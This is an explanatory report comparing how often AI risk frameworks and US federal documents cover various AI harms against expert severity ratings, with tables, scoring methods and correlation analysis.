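# Why some AI harms get attention in risk frameworks while others are neglected

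## What AI risk frameworks are and what it means for a harm to be neglected

An AI risk framework is a published document that lists and classifies the harms artificial intelligence may cause. Researchers, standards bodies, governments and companies that build AI all write them. Some harms appear in a great many frameworks and others in hardly any. For example, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI and found that 332 mention security flaws in AI systems, while only 21 mention the concentration of power among those who own or control powerful AI.

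A ratio of nearly sixteen to one suggests neglect but does not prove it. At least 331 of the documents mention neither harm, and many of those had no reason to. The count also does not measure how serious each harm is or whether another law already deals with it.

### Who writes frameworks, and for whom

Researchers mostly write AI risk frameworks to make the field's vocabulary more consistent. A framework usually provides a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for sorting risks, so that readers can compare documents that use different words. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted 1,506 of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains include "environmental harm" and "multi-agent risks", which can arise when AI systems interact. Slattery and colleagues wanted to clear up confusion over words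 like "privacy", which one author uses for a model leaking sensitive training data and another for freedom from government surveillance. The project's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, offers the taxonomy to developers, auditors, regulators and researchers, and Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design.

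Hung and colleagues used the same 24 subdomains for their count, as did a large expert survey on the severity of AI risks. Neither captures a harm that has no subdomain of its own. For example, none of the 24 concerns harm to animals, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether frameworks neglect it.

Voluntary standards give organisations a method for handling risk in their own systems. The main American one is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote on instructions from Congress. Any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI may adopt it. It groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide which risks to prioritise. The overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also lists a profile for generative AI, added in July 2024, and a concept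 note for a critical infrastructure profile, added in April 2026. Harms can also be removed from a standard. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is now revising the text.

Laws, unlike standards, can be enforced. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI uses by risk and attaches duties to each class. According to the law firm DLA Piper, amendments in 2026 changed the timetable for high-risk systems but kept the Act's structure of prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency obligations and rules for general-purpose models. The duties take effect in stages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* dates the rules on general-purpose models to August 2025. The newest prohibition, on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not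 consented and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A company that breaks that ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Because companies need to know what such a law requires and regulators need to know what they may punish, lawmakers have to define a harm as an act or a type of system, which is harder for some harms than for others.

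The remaining kind is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which an AI company names the severe risks it tests for and says what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is an example. The company's staff use the framework to decide whether and how to release a model, and outsiders can use it to hold the company to its commitments. Slattery and colleagues remark that developers' plans may address relatively few risks. A short list is partly intentional, since these policies cover only severe dangers.

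### Coverage, severity and neglect

Coverage means whether and how fully a document addresses a risk. Hung and colleagues measured it with a three-point score. A document gets 1 for a subdomain it never mentions, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for a description of measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the scoring. Two figures come out of it:

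- Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk, which means those scoring 2 or 3.
- Depth is the share of the mentioning documents that treat the risk in detail, which means those scoring 3.

Security flaws have a breadth of 49% (332 of 684 documents) and a depth of 22% (73 of those 332). Concentration of power has a breadth of 3% and a depth of 5%. Depth is not very informative when so few documents mention a risk: the 5% is one document out of 21, so one more detailed treatment would have doubled it.

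The scoring counts a document as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. A description of how an agency will oversee AI does not count as coverage of "governance failure" unless the text explains how oversight might fail. Similarly, a bill that gave universities cheap computing power, and so reduced the dominance of the largest companies, would score nothing for concentration of power unless it named that danger. Coverage scores therefore measure attention to a harm, and the actual protection against it may be greater or smaller.

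Severity is how much harm a risk is expected to do, counting both likelihood and size. Risk managers usually combine the two as well; NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. No one can observe the severity of most AI risks directly, so researchers ask experts. One method is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion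 in losses.

The severity score is the average level, weighted by probability. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3, "substantial", and another puts 40 on level 2, 40 on level 3 and 20 on level 5. Both score 3.0 (for the second, 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 5), but only the second sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. The levels are also not evenly spaced. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" went up to a million deaths, so a small difference in average score can mean a very large difference in expected deaths. It therefore helps to look at the probability of catastrophe alongside the average.

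The ratings have other weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more about it than their peers. Their severity scale covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to democratic norms, but left out harm to AI systems themselves. They caution against reading the low score for "AI welfare and rights" as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

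A harm is neglected when frameworks cover it less than its severity warrants. We can't say exactly how much coverage a given severity warrants, because severity is a score out of five and coverage is a percentage of documents. Hung and colleagues had the same problem when they compared document coverage with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is, and they advise reading the resulting gaps as a relative ranking. For individual harms, too, it makes much more sense to say that frameworks neglect one harm compared with others of similar severity than to say that they neglect it by a definite amount.

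### Four innocent reasons for leaving a harm out

Even when few documents cover a severe harm, the others may have good reasons for leaving it out. The simplest is that a document has a narrower purpose. One of the 684 federal documents is a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up hydrology research fellowships at the National Weather Service. It mentions machine learning as a possible research priority, and nobody would expect it to discuss who controls AI. Researchers also narrow their scope. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and of their 74 documents, 13 dealt with large language models and 10 with generative AI. But they had already excluded documents on a single category of risk or a single industry, so the rest could reasonably be expected to be somewhat general.

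Narrow purposes explain why counts are low for all harms better than they explain why one harm has a higher count than another. The hydrology fellowships have no more to do with security flaws than with concentrated power. Purpose could account for the sixteen-to-one ratio only if legislators took up projects that raise security questions far more often than projects that raise questions about concentrated power, and we would still need to explain why they did.

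Other law may already cover a harm that seems neglected. Hung and colleagues took their documents from an archive that typically leaves out general laws, even those that apply to AI. They point out that this is partly why finance and health care, which are heavily regulated in general, look thinly covered. For concentration of power, the most obvious general law to consider is competition law. The Delphi ratings offer some evidence on whether it is adequate, because the experts were to assume that governments and organisations carry on with their existing practices. An expert who thought competition law adequate should therefore have rated the risk lower. This evidence is limited because the panel came from 37 countries, and its members may have had quite different legal systems in mind, or none in particular.

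A harm may also receive little attention because it is minor. NIST accepts that a low-risk use of AI can receive lower priority, and a list that gave every conceivable harm equal space would be of little use. The experts did not consider concentration of power minor. They gave it an average severity of 3.47, fourth of the 24 risks and just behind the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, and an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030. An author also cannot infer that a harm is minor because nobody has measured it. NIST states that a failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

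Lastly, there may be nothing useful to do about the harm, or nothing that the document's readers could do. This reason is the hardest to check. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work or how tractable each risk is, so their ranking of risks by danger gives little indication of where effort would help. They did ask the experts to rate every risk again, assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. For concentration of power, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 18% to 11%, which suggests that the experts thought something could be done, although each was free to imagine different measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues more than 2,200 proposals from 47 frameworks, tagged by the risk each addresses, but their inclusion is not evidence that they work. Even if no safeguard works against a severe risk, Saeri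 and colleagues note that it might call for restricting deployment or helping society adapt, and a framework could mention those responses.

### What coverage might follow

Two questions remain once these reasons are on the table. Does coverage follow severity? And if it does not, what does it follow?

There are five possible explanations for why frameworks neglect some harms, and more than one may be true. Harms may get more attention when statutes already supply categories for them and an agency to enforce the rules. This is different from leaving out a harm because existing law makes further coverage unnecessary. Harms that engineers can test for may also get more attention, because a framework can set definite requirements for them. Companies and governments may favour lists that suit their commercial or political interests. The communities that write frameworks may list the harms their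 own members already study. Finally, sudden, visible incidents may draw attention to the harms that cause them, while harms that build up slowly are overlooked.

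## Document counts of which harms are covered

AI risk frameworks and US federal documents on AI leave out different harms. Of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository, 41% mention concentrated power, compared with 3% of the federal documents, and 38% mention environmental harm, compared with 6%. Both groups rarely mention the welfare of AI systems or risks from interactions between AI systems. The reliability of these numbers depends on how the researchers collected the documents and defined the categories.

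### How researchers make a count

Slattery and colleagues built the Repository in four steps. They collected frameworks, extracted the risks, sorted the risks into a taxonomy and counted.

To collect frameworks for the MIT AI Risk Repository, researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They looked for English-language work that combined AI with a word like "risk" or "harm" and a word like "framework" or "taxonomy". Two people screened the results with software that learns from their decisions and shows the most likely matches first. The team tested the software on four papers that a good search should find. It found three but ranked the fourth several thousand places down, so the team switched to a different model, which placed that paper in its first two suggestions. They also followed citations and asked experts to suggest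 missing frameworks. The first version, released in August 2024, had 43 frameworks. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three later rounds that added 31 more, mostly on the recommendation of experts and the public.

The team wanted broad, original classifications. They excluded book chapters, theses, editorials, documents on a single harm or industry, and anything that only discussed other people's frameworks. They adopted the rule against single-harm documents after registering their study plan. The rule is sensible for building a general taxonomy, but it means that a harm can have a large specialist literature and still look neglected in the count.

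Five people then copied out the risks word for word, and three people sorted them into subdomains. Only one person sorted each risk, and the team acknowledge that doing the work in duplicate would have reduced error. A framework counts as covering a subdomain if at least one of its risks belongs there, even if that risk is only a single line. Two of the 74 frameworks contained no risks that the team could sort, so the percentages are shares of the other 72.

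A language model classified the documents in the federal count. They come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains. AGORA collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers from MIT and CSET ran a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents, a number that has since passed 1,000. Hung and colleagues kept the 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

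With 24 subdomains, that makes 16,416 scores. Six documents give little reason to trust so many. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* describes the results as indicative and reports that a systematic validation study is under way.

### What the two counts found

The table gives the share of frameworks in the Repository's first and current versions that mention each subdomain. It also gives the number of federal documents that mention the subdomain (breadth in brackets) and the number that treat it in detail (depth in brackets).

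| Subdomain | Frameworks, 2024 | Frameworks, 2026 | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 63% | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 54% | 60% | 160 or 112 | 62 or 48 |
| Loss of privacy | 61% | 56% | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 56% | 261 (38%) | 71 (27%) |
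| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 41% | 51% | 130 (19%) | 50 (38%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 46% | 49% | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 34% | 44% | 36 (5%) | 7 (19%) |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 37% | 41% | 21 (3%) | 1 (5%) |
| Environmental harm | 32% | 38% | 38 (6%) | 2 (5%) |
| False or misleading information | 39% | 37% | 91 (13%) | 25 (27%) |
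| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 34% | 37% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 32% | 34% | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
| Loss of human agency | 27% | 34% | 64 (9%) | 16 (25%) |
| Exposure to toxic content | 34% | 33% | 38 (6%) | 17 (45%) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24% | 33% | 82 (12%) | 24 (29%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 32% | 16 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
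| Lack of transparency | 27% | 30% | 163 (24%) | 72 (44%) |
| Governance failure | 32% | 27% | 267 (39%) | 107 (40%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 20% | 26% | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 21% | 251 (37%) | 41 (16%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 20% | 16% | 84 (12%) | 32 (38%) |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12% | 16% | 41 (6%) | 12 (29%) |
| Multi-agent risks | no category | 7% | 9 (1%) | 1 (11%) |
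| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% | 0 (0%) | none |

Two rows have alternative figures because the appendix to the federal count puts the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under the fraud label, and vice versa. One category has 160 mentions and the other has 112, but it is unclear which is which.

The widest framework, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, and two frameworks cover only one. Five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks. AI welfare appears in two, a literature review from 2016 and a 2025 framework led by Risto Uuk, a co-author of the Repository. Five frameworks, all from 2024 or 2025, mention multi-agent risks. That is about one in six of the frameworks from those two years, so the overall figure of 7% partly reflects how recent the subject is.

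Between the two versions, coverage of disinformation and surveillance rose by ten percentage points, as did coverage of inequality and worse jobs, while coverage of privacy and governance failure each fell by five. These changes may not show a trend, because the added frameworks reflect what people happened to recommend and are not all newer than the original ones (one is a 2018 review of research on artificial general intelligence). More than half of the 31 additions mention inequality or worse jobs, compared with about a third of the original set. Each framework in the first version also accounted for more than two percentage points, and the increase for AI welfare from 2% to 3% reflects a change from one document to two.

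Slattery and colleagues also recorded when each risk arises. Of the risks in the frameworks, 62% were described as arising after an AI system's deployment and 13% before it, and the rest were ambiguous or covered both. The frameworks therefore cover harm from finished systems much more than harm during development. Slattery and colleagues do not call this a fault, because the right split would depend on how frequent and severe each kind of risk is, which their review did not measure.

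Federal documents often mention a subdomain without covering it in detail. More of them mention security vulnerabilities than any other subdomain, but 259 of those 332 documents do so only briefly. Governance failure has the most detailed treatments, with 107, followed by security vulnerabilities (73), lack of transparency (72) and lack of robustness (71). The lowest-ranked subdomains are nearly the same by either measure. They include concentrated power, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort and AI welfare, which have two detailed treatments in total.

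Three subdomains each appear in 38 federal documents, but 17 documents cover toxic content in detail, compared with 10 for AI systems that pursue their own goals and 2 for environmental harm. Only detail about remedies counts, so a long and careful analysis of data centres' water use would not qualify if it proposed nothing.

The kinds of document in the archive explain part of the pattern. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents and the rest of public administration in 392, whereas finance comes up in 93 and arts, entertainment and recreation in 47. Much of this material concerns the government's own use of AI, including in defence, and people who write rules for military and administrative software have more reason to worry about hacking than about image generators' effect on illustrators' incomes. AGORA also has separate entries for individual sections of some acts, such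 as the section of the flood-forecasting law on research fellowships, so one large act can add several documents to the count. The count also gives a minor provision the same weight as a major executive order, a limitation that Hung and colleagues acknowledge.

### Earlier counts of ethics guidelines

Before there were many risk frameworks, researchers counted the principles in AI ethics guidelines. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68, sustainability in 14, and solidarity in 6. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80% of them. It also listed subjects that the guidelines mostly left out, including existential threats from AI, machine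 consciousness, and the hidden social and ecological costs of building AI systems.

Some of those omissions have since become common topics. Nearly half of the frameworks in the Repository now discuss AI systems that pursue their own goals, and 38% mention environmental harm, whereas 17% of the guidelines in the 2019 study mentioned sustainability. Machine consciousness, which would fall under AI welfare in the Repository, is still almost absent. Fairness and privacy were among the most common topics in 2019 and 2020 and still are.

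The comparison is rough because principles and risks are different things to count. Transparency was the most common principle in 2019, at 87%, yet only 30% of the Repository's frameworks list a lack of transparency as a risk. Almost anyone can endorse transparency as an ideal, but someone listing harms may well leave out opacity because they see it as something that makes other harms harder to detect. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that people have lost interest in transparency.

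### How the categories affect the numbers

The 24 subdomains grew out of a taxonomy of language model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Slattery and colleagues chose it as a starting point because it was comprehensive and widely cited. It had six areas and 20 specific risks. A member of the team tried to sort 100 risks from the database into it, and the ones that did not fit were mostly about AI systems that fail or that attackers can compromise. The team added a seventh domain for failures and safety problems, along with subdomains for security, AI races and poor governance. They then sorted another 100 risks, followed by the remaining 577, and adjusted the categories each time. They added AI welfare during this process, and multi-agent risks became the 24th subdomain after the 2024 version.

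Other choices in building the taxonomy would have given different counts. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain for a while, but the final taxonomy groups them with cyberattacks and all other weapons. The count therefore doesn't show how many frameworks mention lethal autonomous weapons.

A narrower category nearly always has a lower count, so defining a harm narrowly enough can make it look neglected. In 2024, 73% of frameworks mentioned something in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, but only 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, one of its six subdomains. Late in the process, the team split another subdomain into "AI pursuing its own goals" and "dangerous capabilities". The first now appears in 49% of frameworks and the second in 26%, which makes dangerous capabilities look like a minor topic. But nearly all the frameworks that mention dangerous capabilities also mention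 AI pursuing its own goals, and the original subdomain would have appeared in 51% of frameworks if the team had not split it.

Broad categories, by contrast, can overstate how often a harm is covered. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" combines the concern that a few companies or governments may come to dominate everyone else with the concern that some people lack the money, hardware or skills to benefit from AI. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy lists only the second, under disparate access to benefits, but the Repository still counts it towards this subdomain. The share of frameworks that discuss concentrated power is therefore probably below 41%. The same goes for the 21 federal documents, since Hung and colleagues used the same definition.

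A harm with no category of its own can be counted under another category. One of the 74 frameworks, published by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker in 2023, is about the harm AI can do to animals. The Repository records it only under environmental harm, although that subdomain is defined in terms of energy, materials and carbon emissions. The framework therefore adds one to the total for the environment but doesn't add to any total for animals.

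The coders also had to put each risk in a single subdomain, even when it belonged in two. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI includes a risk called "information security", which covers both AI-assisted hacking and attacks on AI systems. The Repository lists the profile under cyberattacks but not under security vulnerabilities. By this count, security vulnerabilities appear in 34% of frameworks, but cases like this suggest the real share is higher.

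The 74 frameworks are also not independent of each other. Three are successive lists by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two each cover 13 subdomains. Several other lead authors appear twice. When a team publishes a revised list, the document count rises for every harm on it, even though no one new has taken an interest in that harm. The taxonomy also fits the three Weidinger lists unusually well, because it was developed from one of them.

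Counting documents ranks harms differently from counting risks. Toxic content makes up 8% of all the risks in the database and unfair discrimination 6%, yet toxic content appears in about half as many frameworks. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all risks and competitive dynamics only 1%, but three times as many frameworks mention competitive dynamics as mention multi-agent risks. Authors who divide toxic content into hate speech, violence, profanity and so on produce many entries from one concern. The share of documents is the better measure of neglect because it depends less on how finely each author divides risks.

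### Misreadings by the language model

The language model also introduced errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model did not interpret "governance failure" accurately enough to support the finding that it is among the most covered risks. AI policy documents all discuss governance, and the model tended to treat this as discussion of how governance might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since described this as a general bias towards finding coverage where governance-related language is present. Hung and colleagues' scoring rules include an instruction to avoid this mistake. However, they report that governance-related risks receive comparatively high attention without giving an error rate for the 267 documents behind that finding, so it is safer to set the finding aside.

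The competitive dynamics subdomain may have a similar problem. It covers races that push developers or countries into releasing unsafe systems. Much federal writing on AI is about staying ahead of China, and a language model could easily misclassify a call to win the race as a warning about racing. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why the subdomain has a breadth of 37% in federal documents and a share of only 21% among frameworks that set out to list risks.

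The low counts are more reliable. The known error adds mentions, so if it affected the count of 21 for concentrated power, that count is too high. Concentrated power would match security vulnerabilities only if the model had missed more than 300 documents that mention it.

### Other documents and other languages

Neither count is globally representative. Slattery and colleagues included only documents available in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate others. These include some Chinese work, such as the 2024 framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which covers 15 subdomains. Most of AGORA's documents are American, though it includes some from other countries. We don't know whether frameworks in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic would show the same gaps.

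*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) is a small count that provides a useful check because it uses different documents and categories. It scored 21 prominent laws, declarations, voluntary standards and company policies on 29 risks. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention without provisions, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions with enforcement. The average of all 609 scores was 0.64. Of its eight risk categories, "alignment and control" scored highest, at 1.04, and "economic and systemic" lowest, at 0.30. One person chose the documents and assigned the scores, so small differences mean little.

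Alignment looks much more neglected in the federal count than in Franklin's documents, with only 6% of federal documents mentioning AI systems that pursue their own goals. Company policies raise Franklin's alignment average, but they do not explain the whole difference. Without the two highest-scoring policies, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the average would still be about 0.9, the highest of any category. The choice of documents probably explains more of the difference. Franklin selected documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, while the 684 federal documents range from defence bills to training for procurement staff.

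Coverage of economic harms is low in both counts, even though they use different taxonomies and scoring systems. Yet 44% of the Repository's frameworks mention inequality and worse jobs, so a lack of awareness among the researchers who list AI risks is unlikely to explain why so few laws and policies deal with these harms.

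## Comparisons of coverage with severity

Experts on AI risk consider several thinly covered harms about as dangerous as heavily covered ones. In the Delphi study, experts still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 even if governments and companies made reasonable efforts to prevent it. Two of these risks (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks) each appear in more than 100 of the 684 federal documents. The other three appear less often, with environmental harm in 38, inequality and unemployment in 36, and concentrated power in 21. This suggests that federal documents neglect some severe harms, but the severity ratings are expert opinion, and the survey's design may have raised some ratings more than others.

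### How the experts made their ratings

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds of the survey in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. The survey carried each expert's earlier answers forward to the next round, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They rated each risk under two scenarios: "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. On the five-point scale, the average severity rating of every risk was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower under pragmatic mitigations.

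Saeri and colleagues give average severities as numbers for the five highest risks and plot the rest in a chart. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* has interactive charts for all 24. Figures for the chance of catastrophe are available for three more risks. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure. Saeri and colleagues write that mitigations reduced the figure for AI pursuing its own goals by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% beforehand. The table lists these eight risks with their coverage in federal documents.

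| Risk | Raters | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 160 or 112 | 62 or 48 |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
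| Environmental harm | 34 | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 3.44 or less | 17% | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |
| Governance failure | 155 | 3.44 or less | 14% | 5–10% | 267 | 107 |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | 91 | 25 |

Only 0.05 points separate the highest average severity from the fifth-highest, and Saeri and colleagues report that scores generally cluster around "substantial", the middle of the scale. The experts disagreed much more about the probability of catastrophe. The risks also rank differently on the two measures. False information has the fifth-highest average severity, but the experts gave at least three risks outside the top five a higher probability of catastrophe.

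The estimated chances of catastrophe are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization. We therefore can't confidently say which of the two the wider population of experts would consider more likely to end in catastrophe.

### Similar ratings and very different coverage

Power centralization has nearly the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks (a difference of 0.02), but far fewer federal documents cover it. Twenty-one documents mention power centralization, and one treats it in detail. Either 112 or 160 mention weapons and cyberattacks, and either 48 or 62 treat them in detail.

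The higher figures for weapons are probably correct. They belong to category 4.2, which is weapons in the Repository's numbering, so Hung and colleagues seem to have swapped the labels for fraud and weapons but not the definitions. The contrast with power centralization is large with either set of figures.

Some of the gap in coverage between weapons and concentrated power comes from the choice of documents. An archive full of defence legislation will naturally contain many mentions of weapons. Among the frameworks in the Repository, 60% mention weapons and cyberattacks and 41% mention power centralization, a much smaller gap than in the federal documents. Concentrated power is therefore far more neglected in federal documents than in the frameworks, which come mostly from researchers.

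Experts gave environmental harm and competitive dynamics about the same chance of catastrophe under business as usual, 17%, but the federal documents mention competitive dynamics 251 times and environmental harm 38 times. This comparison is weaker because the language model may have counted calls to win the AI race as warnings about it, and because only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. Still, 41 documents discuss competitive dynamics in detail and only two do so for environmental harm, so the model would have had to misread many documents to produce the whole gap.

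AI pursuing its own goals has the same estimated chance of catastrophe as environmental harm and appears in the same number of federal documents. But nearly half of the Repository's frameworks mention it. This risk may be neglected in federal documents, but it would be hard to call it neglected in the frameworks.

Federal documents also cover some risks with low severity ratings. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. It appears in 82 federal documents, nearly four times as many as power centralization does, and 24 of those documents discuss it in detail.

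The pattern also appears when non-federal documents are included. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists power centralization and environmental harm among the five least-covered risks in the whole AGORA archive.

The second scenario offers a rough test of whether some harms get little coverage because little can be done about them. Mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by just over two-fifths for weapons and cyberattacks and just under two-fifths for power centralization. If the experts are right, reasonable efforts would help about equally in both cases, so difficulty of mitigation does not explain why so many more documents cover one than the other. The cut for environmental harm was less than a third, so pessimism about remedies might explain a little more there.

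Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into these reductions. The estimate for a risk may fall further because experts consider the risk tractable, because they know work on it has started, or because a high estimate has more room to fall.

### A rank correlation between danger and coverage

Contrasting pairs are easy to find in any list of 24 risks, so it is worth asking whether coverage follows danger in general. A rank correlation compares the order of the risks by danger with their order by coverage. The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient:

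ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of risks and d is the difference between a risk's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Neither Saeri and colleagues nor Hung and colleagues report this coefficient. For the eight risks in the table, ranked once by their chance of catastrophe under business as usual and once by the number of federal documents that mention them, Σd² is 93.5, so ρ is 1 − 561/504, or about −0.1. The calculation uses 160 documents for weapons and treats the three risks at about 17% as tied. Taken at face value, this means the number of documents that mention a risk is almost unrelated to how dangerous the experts consider it.

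However, the result depends heavily on the doubtful counts for governance failure and competitive dynamics. Excluding governance failure raises ρ to about 0.2, and excluding both raises it to about 0.4. If coverage is measured by the share of Repository frameworks, ρ for all eight risks is about 0.2.

None of these values is reliable. With eight pairs, a coefficient has to exceed roughly 0.74 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. The eight are also a selected group that includes the five risks with the highest average severity. If the least severe risks also had the least coverage, leaving them out would hide the relationship.

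A calculation with all 24 risks would solve the selection problem. But if it ranked the risks by average severity, adjacent risks could differ by only 0.01, and a slightly different panel might reorder much of the list. Ranking would also ignore the size of the gaps in coverage, since a move from 21 documents to 36 and a move from 267 to 332 would each count as one place.

Even a perfect calculation might be misleading, because coverage can itself reduce danger. Suppose governments paid most attention to the worst dangers and their rules worked. Experts, who were to assume that existing safeguards would continue, would then rate the remaining danger as moderate, and the correlation between attention and severity could be zero or even negative although governments had chosen their priorities well. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems, the most-mentioned subdomain in federal documents, are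 not among the five most severe risks. Lawmakers may have given them too much attention, or the attention may have helped. (Many of the 684 documents are proposals that never took effect, which limits how much they can have helped.)

This objection is weaker against the comparison of power centralization with weapons, because the experts gave power centralization a high rating despite existing protections. Individual comparisons like this one are better evidence of neglect than a single coefficient for the whole list.

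### Finance and other vulnerable sectors

Hung and colleagues compared coverage with expert opinion in a different way, by sector of the economy. The Delphi panel had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Hung and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked at all the federal documents that mention a risk and calculated what share of them also mention the sector. The difference is what they call the attention divergence. For risk i and sector j:

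AD(i, j) = (vulnerability rating − 1) / 4 − (documents that mention both i and j) / (documents that mention i)

If experts rate a sector 5 for some risk and 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the divergence is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A positive divergence means the sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest.

To obtain one score for each sector, they squared its 24 divergences, took the average and then took the square root:

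Composite AD(j) = √( (1/24) × Σ AD(i, j)² )

Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so a sector with a few very large gaps scores higher than one with many moderate gaps and the same average. It also removes minus signs, so a sector could get a high score from receiving too much attention. This matters little in practice because most gaps are positive. Experts rated most sectors at least moderately vulnerable to most risks, and few documents mention many sectors. A positive score is therefore normal, which is another reason to read the scores only as a ranking.

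Finance and insurance had the largest gap. The median expert rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven risk domains mention it. Public administration had one of the smallest gaps. It appears in more than half of the documents on every domain, although its median vulnerability rating exceeded 4 for only three risks.

Hung and colleagues also calculated a version that takes detail into account. It replaces the sector's share of documents with √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth. For example, if a sector appears in 60% of a risk's documents but gets detailed treatment in only a tenth of those, its adjusted depth is 0.19 and its coverage falls from 0.6 to √(0.6 × 0.19), or 0.34. On this measure, finance and health care have the largest gaps. National security and information (which includes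 publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications) also look worse than before. Many documents mention these two sectors, but not in enough detail to match the experts' high ratings.

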